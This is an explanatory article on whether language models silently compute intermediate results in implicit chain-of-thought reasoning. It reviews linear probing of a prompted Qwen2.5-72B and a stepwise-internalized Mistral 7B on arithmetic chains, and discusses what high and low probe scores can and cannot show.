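# Does implicit chain-of-thought compute intermediate results? Linear probes on trained and prompted language models

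## Reasoning without written steps, and how a linear probe looks for it

A large language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. On problems that take several steps, models usually do better when they write the steps out before the answer. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought. Writing it out is slow because every token needs another run of the model, and researchers have done a good deal of work on getting the answer without it.

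Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, used problems of the following form to compare a model told to answer at once with a model trained to do so:

E = 8; D = E − 5; C = D + 2; B = C + 5; A = B − 1. What is A?

With explicit chain-of-thought, a model writes out steps such as "D = 8 − 5 = 3, C = 3 + 2 = 5, B = 5 + 5 = 10, A = 10 − 1 = 9". If it answers at once, it writes only "9". The question supplies the 8 and the answer is 9, so 3, 5 and 10 are the values that only a step-by-step solution would produce.

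Implicit chain-of-thought means multi-step reasoning, if there is any, that happens inside the model with no steps written. The survey *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines implicit reasoning as a process in which the model first generates a hidden trace and then the answer. This definition assumes that the hidden trace exists, which is the point in question here. The correct reply "9" doesn't show that the model computed the intermediate results 3, 5 and 10, because A also equals 8 − 5 + 2 + 5 − 1, and the model could add those numbers in another order without passing through those results.

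### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which can be shorter than a word. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens*, an introduction to these methods for non-experts, that one Llama model needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information to each token's vector, drawing only on the vectors at that token and earlier ones. A small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, an output step converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the model chooses the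 next token from that distribution.

The answer position is the token from which the model predicts the first token of its answer. If the example's prompt ends in "A=", the answer position is the final equals sign. The model could compute intermediate results earlier, because by the end of "D = E − 5", many tokens before the answer, it has everything it needs to compute 3.

The number of layers still limits how many sequential steps the model can perform, even when the work is spread over the prompt. Each layer builds its hidden states from those of the layer below. If the value 3 first appears after layer 6, at the second equation, then the third equation can use it to compute 5 in layer 7 at the earliest. Every step that depends on the previous one takes at least one more layer, wherever in the prompt it happens. Writing the 3 as a token avoids this limit, because the token enters the model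 at the first layer and all the layers are available again for the next step.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made the argument precise in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. A model's depth limits how many computations it can do one after another without written steps, but writing T steps can raise that number to T. They also trained transformers on four tasks. Modular addition is easy to do in parallel, and a single layer was enough for its simplest form, finding whether a sum is odd or even. The other three tasks, such as repeated squaring, are thought to need sequential steps, and models without written steps either needed many layers or failed.

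*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) quantifies the limit for real models. The paper's motivation is safety, because people can monitor long reasoning if it has to pass through written text. It counts the longest chain of elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, that a model can perform between one readable token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models at maximum input length, the upper bounds run from 4,490 operations for the smallest model listed to 11,662 for the largest. A single layer uses many elementary operations, so these figures don't count reasoning steps, and a model may get nowhere near the bounds. A chain of four small additions and subtractions is well within them, so a model could in theory compute 3, 5 and 10 silently, but this is no evidence that any particular model does.

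### Prompted and trained implicit reasoning

There are two ways to get a model to skip the written steps. In prompted implicit reasoning, an ordinary model with no special training for this receives the problem and an instruction to answer directly. In trained implicit reasoning, the model has been trained to answer without steps, usually by starting with written steps and then removing them. It needs no instruction. Yu's trained model received only the equations, the question and the marker that had come before answers in its training.

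Trained implicit reasoning also differs from the baseline known as "no CoT", in which the model is trained on questions and answers without ever seeing a written step. All three kinds of model output only "9".

The first method for trained implicit reasoning used distillation, in which one model learns from another. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) started with a teacher model that writes its steps. They selected hidden states from the teacher, one vector per layer, and trained a student model to produce the answer from those vectors. They trained a third model, the emulator, to predict the same vectors from the question alone. They then joined the emulator and student and trained the pair on answers. They aimed to replace what they called "horizontal" reasoning, word by word, with "vertical" reasoning, layer by layer.

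On grade-school word problems, the researchers could translate the emulator's predictions back into words before the final joint training, and these looked like the teacher's steps. Joint training raised one model's accuracy from 9.4% to 21.9%, but afterwards the translations no longer made sense. So a model can start from human steps in training and end up using different internal steps.

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, replaced the three models with one. Their method, stepwise internalization, starts with ordinary training on the question x, the full written steps z₁ … zₘ and the answer y. The model learns to minimize

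−log P(y, z₁ … zₘ | x).

The researchers then delete the first few tokens of the chain and carry on training. With s tokens gone, the quantity to minimize becomes

−log P(y, zₛ₊₁ … zₘ | x),

and s grows on a fixed schedule until no steps are left. Applied to the running example, the model would at first write all the results. Later it would have to go from the question straight to "C = 5", with "D = 3" no longer written, and later still straight to "B = 10". By the end the training data hold only the question and "A = 9". Each stage asks for slightly more unwritten work than the one before.

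Training converged when the schedule removed eight tokens per epoch (one pass through the training data), but not when it removed sixteen. The researchers also had to reset the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, at each removal, and to delete a few extra tokens at random about 2% of the time to make the next stage less abrupt. Deleting from the end of the chain instead of the start worked much worse. They suspect that the model can spread early steps over all the tokens of the question but has to fit late steps into the few positions just before the answer.

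The table gives the share of correct answers from both papers. GSM8K is a collection of grade-school word problems. A dash means the papers report no result.

| Model and task | No steps in training | Distillation (2023) | Stepwise internalization (2024) | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 4×4-digit multiplication | 0.29 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 Small, 5×5-digit multiplication | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
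| GPT-2 Small, 9×9-digit multiplication | 0.00 | – | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 Medium, 5×5-digit multiplication | 0.02 | 0.96 | – | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 Medium, GSM8K | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 0.38 | – | 0.51 | 0.68 |

These models are small or old, and their figures are now mainly historical, but two results are still interesting. With distillation, GPT-2 Small (12 layers) nearly always failed at 5×5-digit multiplication and GPT-2 Medium (24 layers) nearly always succeeded, so the researchers suggested that the method needs enough layers for the intermediate calculations. With stepwise internalization, however, GPT-2 Small's 12 layers were enough for 9×9 digits. The written chain for that task runs to 246 tokens, so the model cannot have worked through it at one token per layer. It presumably did much of the multiplication in parallel, which long multiplication allows.

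Later methods have mostly moved away from deleting text. *SIM-CoT* (2025) lists several, including Coconut and CODI, which have the model reason in hidden vectors. The gap between implicit reasoning and written steps has narrowed but not closed. Solgi, Tian and Zhang (2026) report in *LoRi* that implicit methods still often do worse than explicit chain-of-thought, though their own distillation method comes close. The 2024 approach now has some theoretical support too. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* proves that this kind of training can keep an important benefit of written steps, which is that the model needs far fewer examples to learn certain tasks.

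### How to make a linear probe

Accuracy tables don't show what happens between question and answer. To find out, researchers need to examine the model's hidden states, and the simplest tool for this is the linear probe. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced probes for image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which take readings without changing it.

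Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether the value of C is present at the answer position after layer 20. The numbers here follow Yu's set-up. The experimenter generates 2,000 problems like the example but with different numbers, keeping every result between 0 and 19. The experimenter then runs the model on each problem, saves the hidden state h at the answer position after layer 20, and labels it with the true value of C, which is 5 for the running example.

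The probe is the function

softmax(Wh + b).

W is a table of weights with one row for each of the 20 possible values, and b is a list of 20 constants. Each row gives one score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in h plus a constant. The softmax turns the scores z₁ … z₂₀ into probabilities by the rule pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the probe guesses the value with the highest probability. Training adjusts W and b on 1,600 of the problems and leaves the language model's weights unchanged. The probe's accuracy is the share of correct guesses on the other 400 problems, where random guessing would get about 5%.

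Each probe covers one result at one layer, so the experimenter repeats the procedure for every layer and every result. For a 32-layer model and the five results of the example, that makes 160 probes. Plotting the scores by layer gives one curve per result, which shows at what depth, if any, that value becomes readable.

The curve rises partly because later layers put information into a form that a weighted sum can pick out. Alain and Bengio point out that a network's layers never add information about its input. Yet in an image network called ResNet-50, the error of their probes fell from 0.94 after the first block of layers to 0.31 after the last. In a language model, the curve can also rise because information moves between tokens. At the bottom of the stack, the hidden state at the final "=" encodes little more than an equals sign, which is the same in every problem. If a probe can read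 C there twenty layers up, then either C itself or the numbers that determine it must have arrived from other tokens.

The probe is restricted to weighted sums because a more powerful classifier that found 8, 5 and 2 in the hidden state could learn to compute 8 − 5 + 2 itself, and its success would then reflect its own arithmetic. A linear probe is less able to do this, though it sometimes can. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes this concern and a more basic one. Because the probe and the model are trained separately, a good score shows that hidden states and values are correlated, but not whether the model uses the values.

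### Readable, computed, used

There are three separate questions here: whether the value can be read from the hidden states, whether the model computed it, and whether the answer depends on it.

Like a probe, the logit lens tests what can be read from a hidden state. It applies the model's own output step directly to a hidden state from a middle layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens. It needs no training. The blogger nostalgebraist, who proposed it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, warned that it gives only a partial view, since a hidden state may hold information that does not correspond to any likely next token.

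A value that can be read from the model's hidden states may not have been computed by the model. In the running example, C is 5, but the digit 5 also appears twice in the question. If the logit lens shows a "5" at the answer position, the model may have computed C, or attention may have copied the digit from the prompt. The values 3 and 10 don't appear in the question, so finding them is better evidence of computation.

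Researchers have to intervene on the model's hidden states to find out whether its answer depends on a value. The standard method is activation patching. They save hidden states from a run on one prompt, substitute them for the corresponding states in a run on another, and check whether the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise choosing two prompts that differ only in the fact of interest. In the example, the second prompt could begin with E = 7, which makes the later results 2, 4, 9 and 8. If patching some hidden states from that run into the original one changes the answer from 9 to 8, those states carried the information that changed it.

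A probe can read a value at a token where the model doesn't use it. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) asked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to name the capital of the country where a given city lies. The model never writes the country's name. At the last token of the prompt, from layer 12 upwards, a probe identified the country with 0.92 to 1.00 accuracy. Yet when Merin replaced the entire hidden state at that token with one from a question about another country, the answer stayed the same. The model had used the country at an earlier token.

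## A prompted 72B model and a trained 7B model compared

When Deng and colleagues introduced stepwise internalization, they suggested that probes might help interpret the hidden states of models trained that way. Yu applied linear probes to one of those models and to a much larger model that was only instructed to answer immediately. The probes recovered the trained model's intermediate results but hardly any of the prompted model's. The models also differ in many other ways, so it is hard to say how much of the contrast comes from training.

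### The problems and the two models

Every problem in the study is a chain like the running example (E = 8; D = E − 5; C = D + 2; B = C + 5; A = B − 1). Each equation after the first adds a number to the previous result or subtracts a number from it. The chains have three, four or five steps, counting the starting value as the first. The running example therefore has five steps but four operations, and a three-step problem has one intermediate result between the starting value and the answer.

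Yu spread the results evenly over the whole numbers from 0 to 19, so a probe can't score well by always guessing a common number. With 400 test problems per probe, the standard error is about one percentage point for scores near chance (5%) and 2.5 points for scores near 50%. Small bumps in the curves may therefore be noise, but sampling error doesn't explain a value becoming clearly readable.

All the probes take their input from the answer position, so they would not detect a value that the model computes while processing the second equation but never passes on to the last token.

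The prompted model was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose chat model from Alibaba with 72 billion parameters and 80 layers. Yu ran it in a compressed form that stores each weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16, and averaged its layers in pairs, leaving 40 readings per problem.

The trained model was a 32-layer Mistral 7B that had gone through stepwise internalization on grade-school word problems. GSM8K has only about 7,000 training problems, so for their 2023 distillation work Deng and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate about 400,000 more and kept 378,000 after cleaning. The later work on stepwise internalization used the same enlarged set. A typical problem gives the number of history books and literature books someone owns and asks for the total. The written steps the training removes are short, with a median of about 20 tokens.

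Mistral therefore learned to skip steps on stories about everyday quantities, but Yu tested it on chains of letters. Mistral's prompt kept the familiar marker before the answer, while Qwen's had no comparable token. The method's code repository, *Internalize CoT Step by Step*, describes training examples in which such markers separate the question, the steps and the answer.

### What the probes could read

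In Qwen, the probes could read the first value and the last one. The values in between were hardly readable at any layer.

Neither of the readable values is much evidence about reasoning, because we would expect a probe to find both in any model that gets the problem right, whatever its method. The first value is in the question, so attention only has to copy it to the answer position. The last is the answer, which the model is about to write. The model's output step is close to a linear probe, so when Qwen answers correctly, at least the first token of the answer must be readable at the final layer. Merin notes that Qwen2.5 models use a separate token for each digit, so the first token of "14" is just "1". A probe that could read only this first token would still identify half of the 20 possible answers.

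In Mistral, by contrast, the steps become readable one after another as the layers go up, in the order a person would work them out. The second step becomes readable from about layer 20 in three-step problems and from about layer 23 in four-step problems, where the remaining steps follow. In five-step problems, the sequence is still incomplete at the final layer.

Yu concludes that the trained model does calculate the intermediate steps. The orderly sequence is good evidence that the model does something stepwise, but it is less clear where the calculation takes place. The delay from layer 20 to layer 23 is relevant to that question.

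In both short and long problems, the second step adds a number to the starting value or subtracts a number from it. Attention draws only on earlier tokens, so the hidden states at the second equation can't depend on how many equations follow, except to the extent that the choice of letters reveals this. If the model computes the second step at that equation, it should finish at about the same layer in both kinds of problem. The extra three layers must then come from what happens later in the prompt.

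This could happen in at least two ways. The model may compute the value early, at the second equation, and the value may take longer to reach the answer position when the chain is longer. The curves would then show the order in which results arrive, which may not be the order in which the model computed them. Alternatively, the model may do the work at or near the answer position, first tracing the chain backwards from A to B to C until it reaches a known number. A longer chain takes more tracing, which would delay the first calculation. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning inside language models, describes a small transformer that learned to do something similar. It was trained to find paths in tree diagrams, and it works backwards from the goal, climbing one level per layer. Yu's data don't distinguish between these explanations,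 since all the readings come from one token.

The five-step result looks like a case of the depth limit, which Pan and colleagues call the primary bottleneck for implicit reasoning. If the delay stayed at three layers per extra step, the second step of a five-step problem would become readable at around layer 26, leaving six layers for the other three. In principle, though, four dependent operations need as few as four layers, and Mistral has 32. Mistral runs out of layers because its procedure seems to start only in the upper part of the network. A differently trained model with the same number of layers might manage longer chains.

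### The model with readable steps is the less accurate one

The table gives the share of correct answers without written steps.

| Model | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted | 99.8% | 83.2% | 65.2% |
| Mistral 7B, trained | 78.2% | 31.9% | 4.8% |

Qwen is more accurate than Mistral at every length, and the gap widens quickly. Qwen loses roughly a fifth of its correct answers with each extra step, while Mistral loses more than half with the fourth step and most of the rest with the fifth. Mistral's 4.8% on five-step problems is about what random guessing among 20 numbers would produce.

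The model with readable intermediate results does worse than the other, which answers almost every three-step problem correctly but shows little trace of the middle value. Readable steps at the answer position are evidently not necessary for a right answer. They aren't sufficient either, because on five-step problems Mistral's early steps can become readable without the model reaching the answer.

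These accuracies also affect how to read the probe scores, because the probes learn to predict the correct value of each step, whatever the model computed. If Mistral works through a five-step problem in order but makes a mistake at the third step, its hidden states may hold a readable wrong number, and the probe will count as failing. The low scores for late steps in long problems may therefore reflect both calculations that never took place and calculations that went wrong. Scoring the correctly answered problems separately would help to distinguish the two, at least for three- and four-step problems, where Mistral gets enough right.

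Mistral was tested here on problems far from its training material, so its poor results don't mean that stepwise internalization works badly in general. On GSM8K itself, it did clearly better than a Mistral trained without any steps. It may be more surprising that a model trained on word problems handles chains of letters at all, and that its intermediate values are readable there.

Yu then reformatted the problems in two ways. One version listed the equations in reverse, from A = B − 1 to E = 8. The other divided all the values by 10, so 8 became 0.8. Neither change alters the steps a person would write down, but accuracy fell for both the prompted and the trained model. Yu takes this as a sign that implicit reasoning is fragile.

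That seems right in practice, but it is weaker evidence about the method the models use, because both changes make the task harder for a transformer in ways that have little to do with guessing. In forward order, a model can compute each result as soon as it has processed the equation. In reverse order, the starting value comes at the end, so the model has to do all the work in the last few tokens. This would also hurt a model that did reason step by step along the prompt. Decimals also split each number into more tokens and make the first token of every answer a 0 or a 1.

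The effect of order may also depend on the problems. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, tested the same Qwen model and three other models on three-step problems in forward, reverse and shuffled order, telling them to answer directly. Order made much less difference than whether the equations subtracted a variable from a number, as in "B = 3 − C", which Yu's chains never do.

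### How the conclusion changed between versions

The study is known for two rather different conclusions because Yu revised it substantially. PromptLayer's summary for practitioners, *Do LLMs Really Reason Step-by-Step?* (2024), dates the paper to 24 November 2024 and an update to 27 December. The paper had its present title by then.

The original title was a flat statement, *LLMs Do Not Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning*. The first versions tested only Qwen and concluded from the missing middle values that language models don't go through the steps when they answer directly. The evidence was slightly more mixed than the title, since the probes could partly read the second step. Those versions also warned that a failed probe does not prove the information is absent.

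The later version adds the trained Mistral and turns the title into a question. It also changes the range of numbers in the problems, so the two versions' probe scores are not directly comparable. It limits the general claim about language models to prompted ones, reports the opposite finding for trained ones, and drops the warning about failed probes.

Adding Mistral improved the study in one respect, by providing a positive control. While every probe for a middle value failed or nearly failed, the set-up might have been unable to find such values in any model. The Mistral result shows that a linear probe trained on 1,600 problems can find them at the answer position when they are there in a suitable form. But Mistral is a different model and had a different prompt, so the result can't establish that the same method would have found the values in Qwen. The warning in the first versions still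 applies, and it would have been better to keep it.

Readers may want to check which version of the study a citation refers to. Lin and colleagues, for instance, cite it as finding that a 70B-class model reaches only about 50% on problems with four reasoning hops. That figure is lower than any of the Qwen figures in the table above and may come from an earlier version.

### Other differences between the models

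A clean test of training would change the training and keep the rest fixed. In Yu's comparison nearly everything changes at once.

| | Prompted model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Mistral 7B |
| Layers | 80, averaged in pairs | 32, probed one by one |
| Numbers in each hidden state | 8,192 | 4,096 |
| Precision of the weights | 4-bit | 16-bit in training |
| Preparation for direct answers | An instruction | Stepwise internalization on word problems |
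| Text before the answer | An ordinary prompt | Markers from training |

Some of these differences, such as precision, probably matter little. Compressing a model does change its hidden states. In *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), a linear classifier could tell the 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit versions of a model apart from the hidden state at the last prompt token, with nearly perfect accuracy through the middle layers. But a change that is the same on every problem need not stop a probe from reading a value that varies between problems, and Yu's probes were trained on the compressed model's own hidden states. Compression also usually reduces performance only slightly. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that it mostly lowered accuracy by 1–4%, though one 4-bit model lost 14% on one task. The 4-bit Qwen still solved 99.8% of the three-step problems.

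Averaging the layers in pairs is also unlikely to have erased the middle values. Each layer in a transformer adds its output to the hidden state it receives, so if h is the state after one layer and u is what the next layer adds, the average of the two is

(h + (h + u)) / 2 = h + u/2.

If the second layer of a pair adds information, that information appears at half strength in the pair's average. It appears at full strength in the next pair's average unless a later layer removes it. Averaging would therefore blur the timing by about a layer, and could weaken a value that exists only briefly.

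The length of the hidden states may matter more. A probe with 20 classes has 163,840 weights for Qwen and 81,920 for Mistral, but only 1,600 training problems in both cases. With so many weights, a probe can fit its training problems perfectly by using accidental features, and it will do well on new problems only if the value stands out clearly. An equally weak trace of a value would therefore be harder to find in Qwen's longer vectors. This can't explain why Qwen's first and last values are readable, but it could cause a probe to miss a middle value that is present but weak. Repeating the Qwen probes with many more problems would have been an easy check, since a computer can generate unlimited problems.

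The difference in prompts affects the role of the answer position. During stepwise internalization, the tokens just before the answer were a natural place for Mistral to compute some of the deleted steps. Qwen's training did not encourage it to collect intermediate results at the last token of this particular prompt. If Qwen computes them, it may well do so at the equations and pass only a later result forward.

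The biggest gap is that Yu did not probe Mistral 7B before stepwise internalization, so we can't tell whether the training created the readable steps or the model already had them. A baseline measurement would be hard to interpret on its own, because an ordinary 7B model rarely solves such problems and a low score for the middle values would reflect its failure at the task. Lin and colleagues cite Yu's study for the observation that models of about this size can hardly do multi-step arithmetic without written steps, which may also explain why the prompted model was so much larger.

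A better control would be a Mistral model trained on the same questions and answers without written steps, which Deng and colleagues trained as a baseline. If probes could read its intermediate results as well as those of the internalized model, then training on direct answers would be enough to produce them, and the gradual removal of written steps would not be the cause. Researchers have since compared networks of the same architecture, trained with and without this gradual removal, on multiplication, where the question is easier to settle.

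### Guessing from experience

Yu suggests, based on the Qwen result, that prompted models "may just rely on experience" instead of strict step-by-step reasoning. This goes well beyond what the probe curves show.

The data support the narrower claim that, at the last token before its answer, Qwen does not hold the middle values in a form that a linear probe can easily learn to detect from 1,600 examples. I would not dismiss this result as a failure of the probe.

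Merin lists Yu's study among those that treat a failed probe as evidence that the model never computed the value, and objects that such probes can miss even a digit copied from the question. But that objection concerns probes that have to work across differently worded questions. On prompts that differ only in their numbers, Merin's probes read the input numbers with 0.96 to 1.00 accuracy. Yu's problems are close to this second kind, so the failure to find the middle values is some evidence that they are absent at that token. This similarity also makes Mistral's high scores less conclusive, because a probe may get part of its score from copies of the inputs, and Yu's curves don't include a baseline for that.

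None of this shows that Qwen is guessing. If "experience" means remembering problems from its training data, the accuracy figures are strong evidence against that explanation. Five results with 20 possible values each allow up to 3.2 million different five-step problems, not counting changes of letters. Qwen answers 65.2% of such problems correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing, so it must be combining the numbers in the question somehow.

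"Experience" could also mean a habit learned in training that gives the right answer without the usual steps. This reading is more plausible, and Yu's problems allow it. Because no equation subtracts a variable, a model can add up the signed numbers without computing the intermediate results. A probe would then find no 3, 5 or 10, even though the model was still doing arithmetic.

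## What a high or a low probe score can mean

Yu's problems contain only addition and subtraction, which a linear probe can do itself, so the probe may be computing the sums it is meant to detect in the model.

### A probe that does the addition

Suppose that attention has copied the starting value and the added numbers to the answer position, and that the model has done nothing else with them. In the running example, the hidden state h then contains 8, −5, +2, +5 and −1. Suppose also that it contains them linearly, meaning that for each number some weighted sum of the entries of h gives that number. Write E for the starting value and a₁, a₂ and so on for the added numbers with their signs. The result after i additions is

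s = E + a₁ + … + aᵢ.

Every term is a weighted sum of the entries of h, so s is too. The probe only has to add the lists of weights. For C, this gives 8 − 5 + 2 = 5.

Yu's probe chooses among 20 classes, so it needs a score for each class that is highest at the right one. The score 2cs − c² for class c works because it equals s² − (s − c)², and s² is the same for every class, so the class closest to s has the highest score. When s = 5, for example, classes 4, 5 and 6 score 24, 25 and 24. A linear probe can produce this score because, for any given class, the score is a fixed multiple of s minus a constant. The probe is therefore right every time, even though the model has done no addition.

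The hidden state must encode each number with its sign. If it records "5" and "minus" separately, no weighted sum can turn them into −5, because that takes a multiplication. The model must therefore apply the signs itself, but this takes much less computation than working through the chain.

Real copies would also be inexact. Suppose each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The errors accumulate as the probe adds more numbers, and its answer is wrong once the total error exceeds 0.5. It would read E correctly in about 99% of problems, D in 93%, C in 86%, B in 80% and A in 75%. If the copies get clearer from layer to layer, the early results will become readable before the later ones. A probe that adds can therefore produce something like the sequence Yu found in Mistral. Yu describes each curve as starting to rise only once the previous one has reached a certain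 level. Gradually clearer copies fit that description less well, but copies that arrived at the answer position one after another would also produce staggered curves.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) gives direct evidence that models bring numbers together before adding them. It traces how GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, solves problems like 34 + 25. Attention copies both numbers to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18 then combine them, and later layers turn the sum into an output. A probe trained to predict the sum at around layer 13 might well succeed before the model has computed it.

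A linear probe can compute the results of a chain of additions itself, because the task requires only a weighted sum. The usual defence of linear probes, that they are too simple to do the model's computation, therefore fails here. It is reasonable for grammar, where no simple weighted sum of word identities gives the structure of a sentence. Belinkov describes a long disagreement about how complex a probe should be. Some researchers hold that a linear probe shows features the model itself uses, while a complex one may infer features that the model does not use. Others argue for the most complex probe available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information the hidden states contain.

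### How well a probe can do with some of the numbers

A probe can also score above chance from copies of only some of the numbers. Yu drew every result independently from 0 to 19 and used the differences between neighbouring results as the added numbers. The starting value alone therefore gives no information about C, but the added numbers do, because all the results must fit between 0 and 19. For instance, if an equation is C = D + 19, D must be 0 and C must be 19.

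Any n consecutive added numbers determine the differences between n + 1 results, but not their actual values. The four added numbers of the running example put the results at 0, −5, −3, +2 and +1 relative to E. These results span seven units, so they fit between 0 and 19 in 13 positions, all equally likely. A probe that can decode only the differences has to guess among those positions.

One possible rule is always to place the lowest result at 0. It succeeds whenever at least one of the n + 1 results really is 0. Each result avoids 0 with probability 19/20, and they are independent, so the rule is right with probability

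1 − (19/20)ⁿ⁺¹.

No rule can do better, because every placement of a given pattern is equally likely. For C in the running example, this gives the following limits.

| Numbers copied to the answer position | Highest possible score for C |
|---|---|
| None, or only the starting value | 5% |
| +2 | 9.75% |
| +2 and +5 | 14.3% |
| All four added numbers, without the starting value | 22.6% |
| The starting value, −5 and +2 | 100% |

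These limits hold for any probe. A linear probe can reach the 9.75% limit with the same class scores as before, but it may fall short of the 14.3% and 22.6% limits. Still, reading a middle value correctly in 15% of problems is three times the chance rate but is not evidence that the model has calculated anything.

Probes that predict a value by regression can look even better. An added number has a correlation of 0.71 with the result of adding it, simply because it is the difference between that result and the value before it. In the last layers, where the answer is readable, a probe could also work backwards from the answer to an intermediate result, as in 9 + 1 − 5 = 5.

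By the same argument, some low scores are more informative. If a probe can read E but not D, it can't have clean access to the −5 that separates them, because it could then combine the −5 with E to read D. The probes' failure to read the middle values in Qwen therefore suggests that the answer position lacks clean linear copies of both those values and the added numbers.

### When the probe misses a value

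A low probe score has more than one possible explanation. One is that the hidden state does not represent the property, or does not represent it in a usable way. Belinkov quotes several early studies that interpreted low scores this way.

The simplest alternative is that the value is at another token, such as the end of its own equation. The researcher may also have probed for the wrong values. Belinkov points out that a probe can only detect properties that someone has defined in advance. If a model first adds −5, +2, +5 and −1 to get 1 and finally adds 8, its only intermediate result may be 1, which none of Yu's probes tests for.

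A probe may also score low because the hidden states encode a value too weakly to detect with the available data, especially when they have as many dimensions as Qwen's. Each of the 20 possible values appeared in only about 80 of Yu's training problems.

A simplified calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a probe only has to tell 5 from 6, and the average hidden states for the two lie two units apart. Suppose also that each of the d entries varies randomly around its average with a standard deviation of 1. A probe that knew the right direction would be correct 84% of the time. A probe that has to estimate it, by comparing the averages of n examples in all, is correct with a probability of about

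Φ(1 / √(1 + d/n)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 80 examples of each value, this comes to 55% for vectors of Qwen's length (d = 8,192) and 58% for Mistral's (d = 4,096), against 50% for a coin toss. With a hundred times as many examples, the Qwen figure would rise to 79%. Real hidden states vary mainly along far fewer directions than they have entries, especially when the prompts differ only in their numbers, so the actual handicap is smaller. But a probe can clearly miss a value that is present and moderately distinct.

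### Numbers on lines and circles

How a model encodes numbers also affects what a probe can read. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) compared linear probes with small neural network probes. The neural network probes showed no clear advantage, which suggests that number values lie roughly along a line in the hidden states.

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, disagreed. They trained probes to identify the numbers 0 to 999 from the vectors that models assign to them before the first layer, then tested the probes on numbers left out of training. Linear regression recovered the values poorly, but a probe designed to detect wave-like patterns was almost perfect on nearly every model. They concluded that earlier low scores came from using the wrong kind of probe. The exception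 was OLMo 2 32B, where the wave probe also did badly. That model answered 99.95% of simple additions correctly, so the probe's low score can hardly mean that the model encodes numbers imprecisely.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's hidden state for a number is approximately a combination of one straight line and several circles, on which numbers repeat with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, for example, 3, 13 and 23 share a position.

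A circle defeats regression but need not defeat a classifier like Yu's. If a model stores x on a circle with period T, the hidden state contains cos(2πx/T) and sin(2πx/T). Neither keeps rising with x, so on a short circle no weighted sum of the two comes close to x. A classifier can instead give class c the score

cos(2πc/T) · cos(2πx/T) + sin(2πc/T) · sin(2πx/T) = cos(2π(x − c)/T).

For each class c, this is a weighted sum with fixed weights, and it is highest when c = x. If T is 10, classes 3 and 13 tie, and the probe needs a circle with a longer period, or a line, to separate them. Kadlčík and colleagues could not use an ordinary classifier, because each number has only one initial vector, so the test numbers would never have appeared in the classifier's training data. Yu's probes were trained on many examples of every value, so a circular encoding alone is a weak explanation for the probes'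 failure on Qwen.

Encoding numbers on circles also makes it harder for a linear probe to add them. The position of x + y on a circle depends on products such as cos(2πx/T) · cos(2πy/T), which a linear probe can't compute from separate copies of x and y. If a model stored its copies only on short circles, a probe could read the sum only after the model had computed it. The linear part of GPT-J's encoding does let a linear probe add, and so does the circle with period 100, which is nearly straight between 0 and 19. But Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that purely linear addition would be much less accurate in GPT-J, because the linear part is noisy. This makes it somewhat less likely that Mistral's high scores come entirely from the probe doing the addition, though Yu did not examine how Mistral encodes numbers.

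Newer work partly reconciles the linear and non-linear accounts. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) finds that numbers are spaced roughly logarithmically, with small numbers further apart than large ones. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch, so linear probes can still recover the values. The two accounts may differ little over a range as short as 0 to 19.

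A periodic encoding can still be hard to read if other variation is much larger. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained several kinds of network on the same text and probed their number vectors for the last digit (the remainder after division by 10). On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of network, stayed at chance even though its vectors had a stronger pattern repeating every ten numbers. The researchers prove that such a pattern is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to succeed. On the ordinary number line, for example, a number's position determines its last digit, but the numbers ending in 3 are scattered among all the others, so no weighted sum picks them out. The probe's success depends on how far apart the groups are compared with the spread within each group. In the LSTM's vectors,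 that ratio was about a hundredth of the transformer's.

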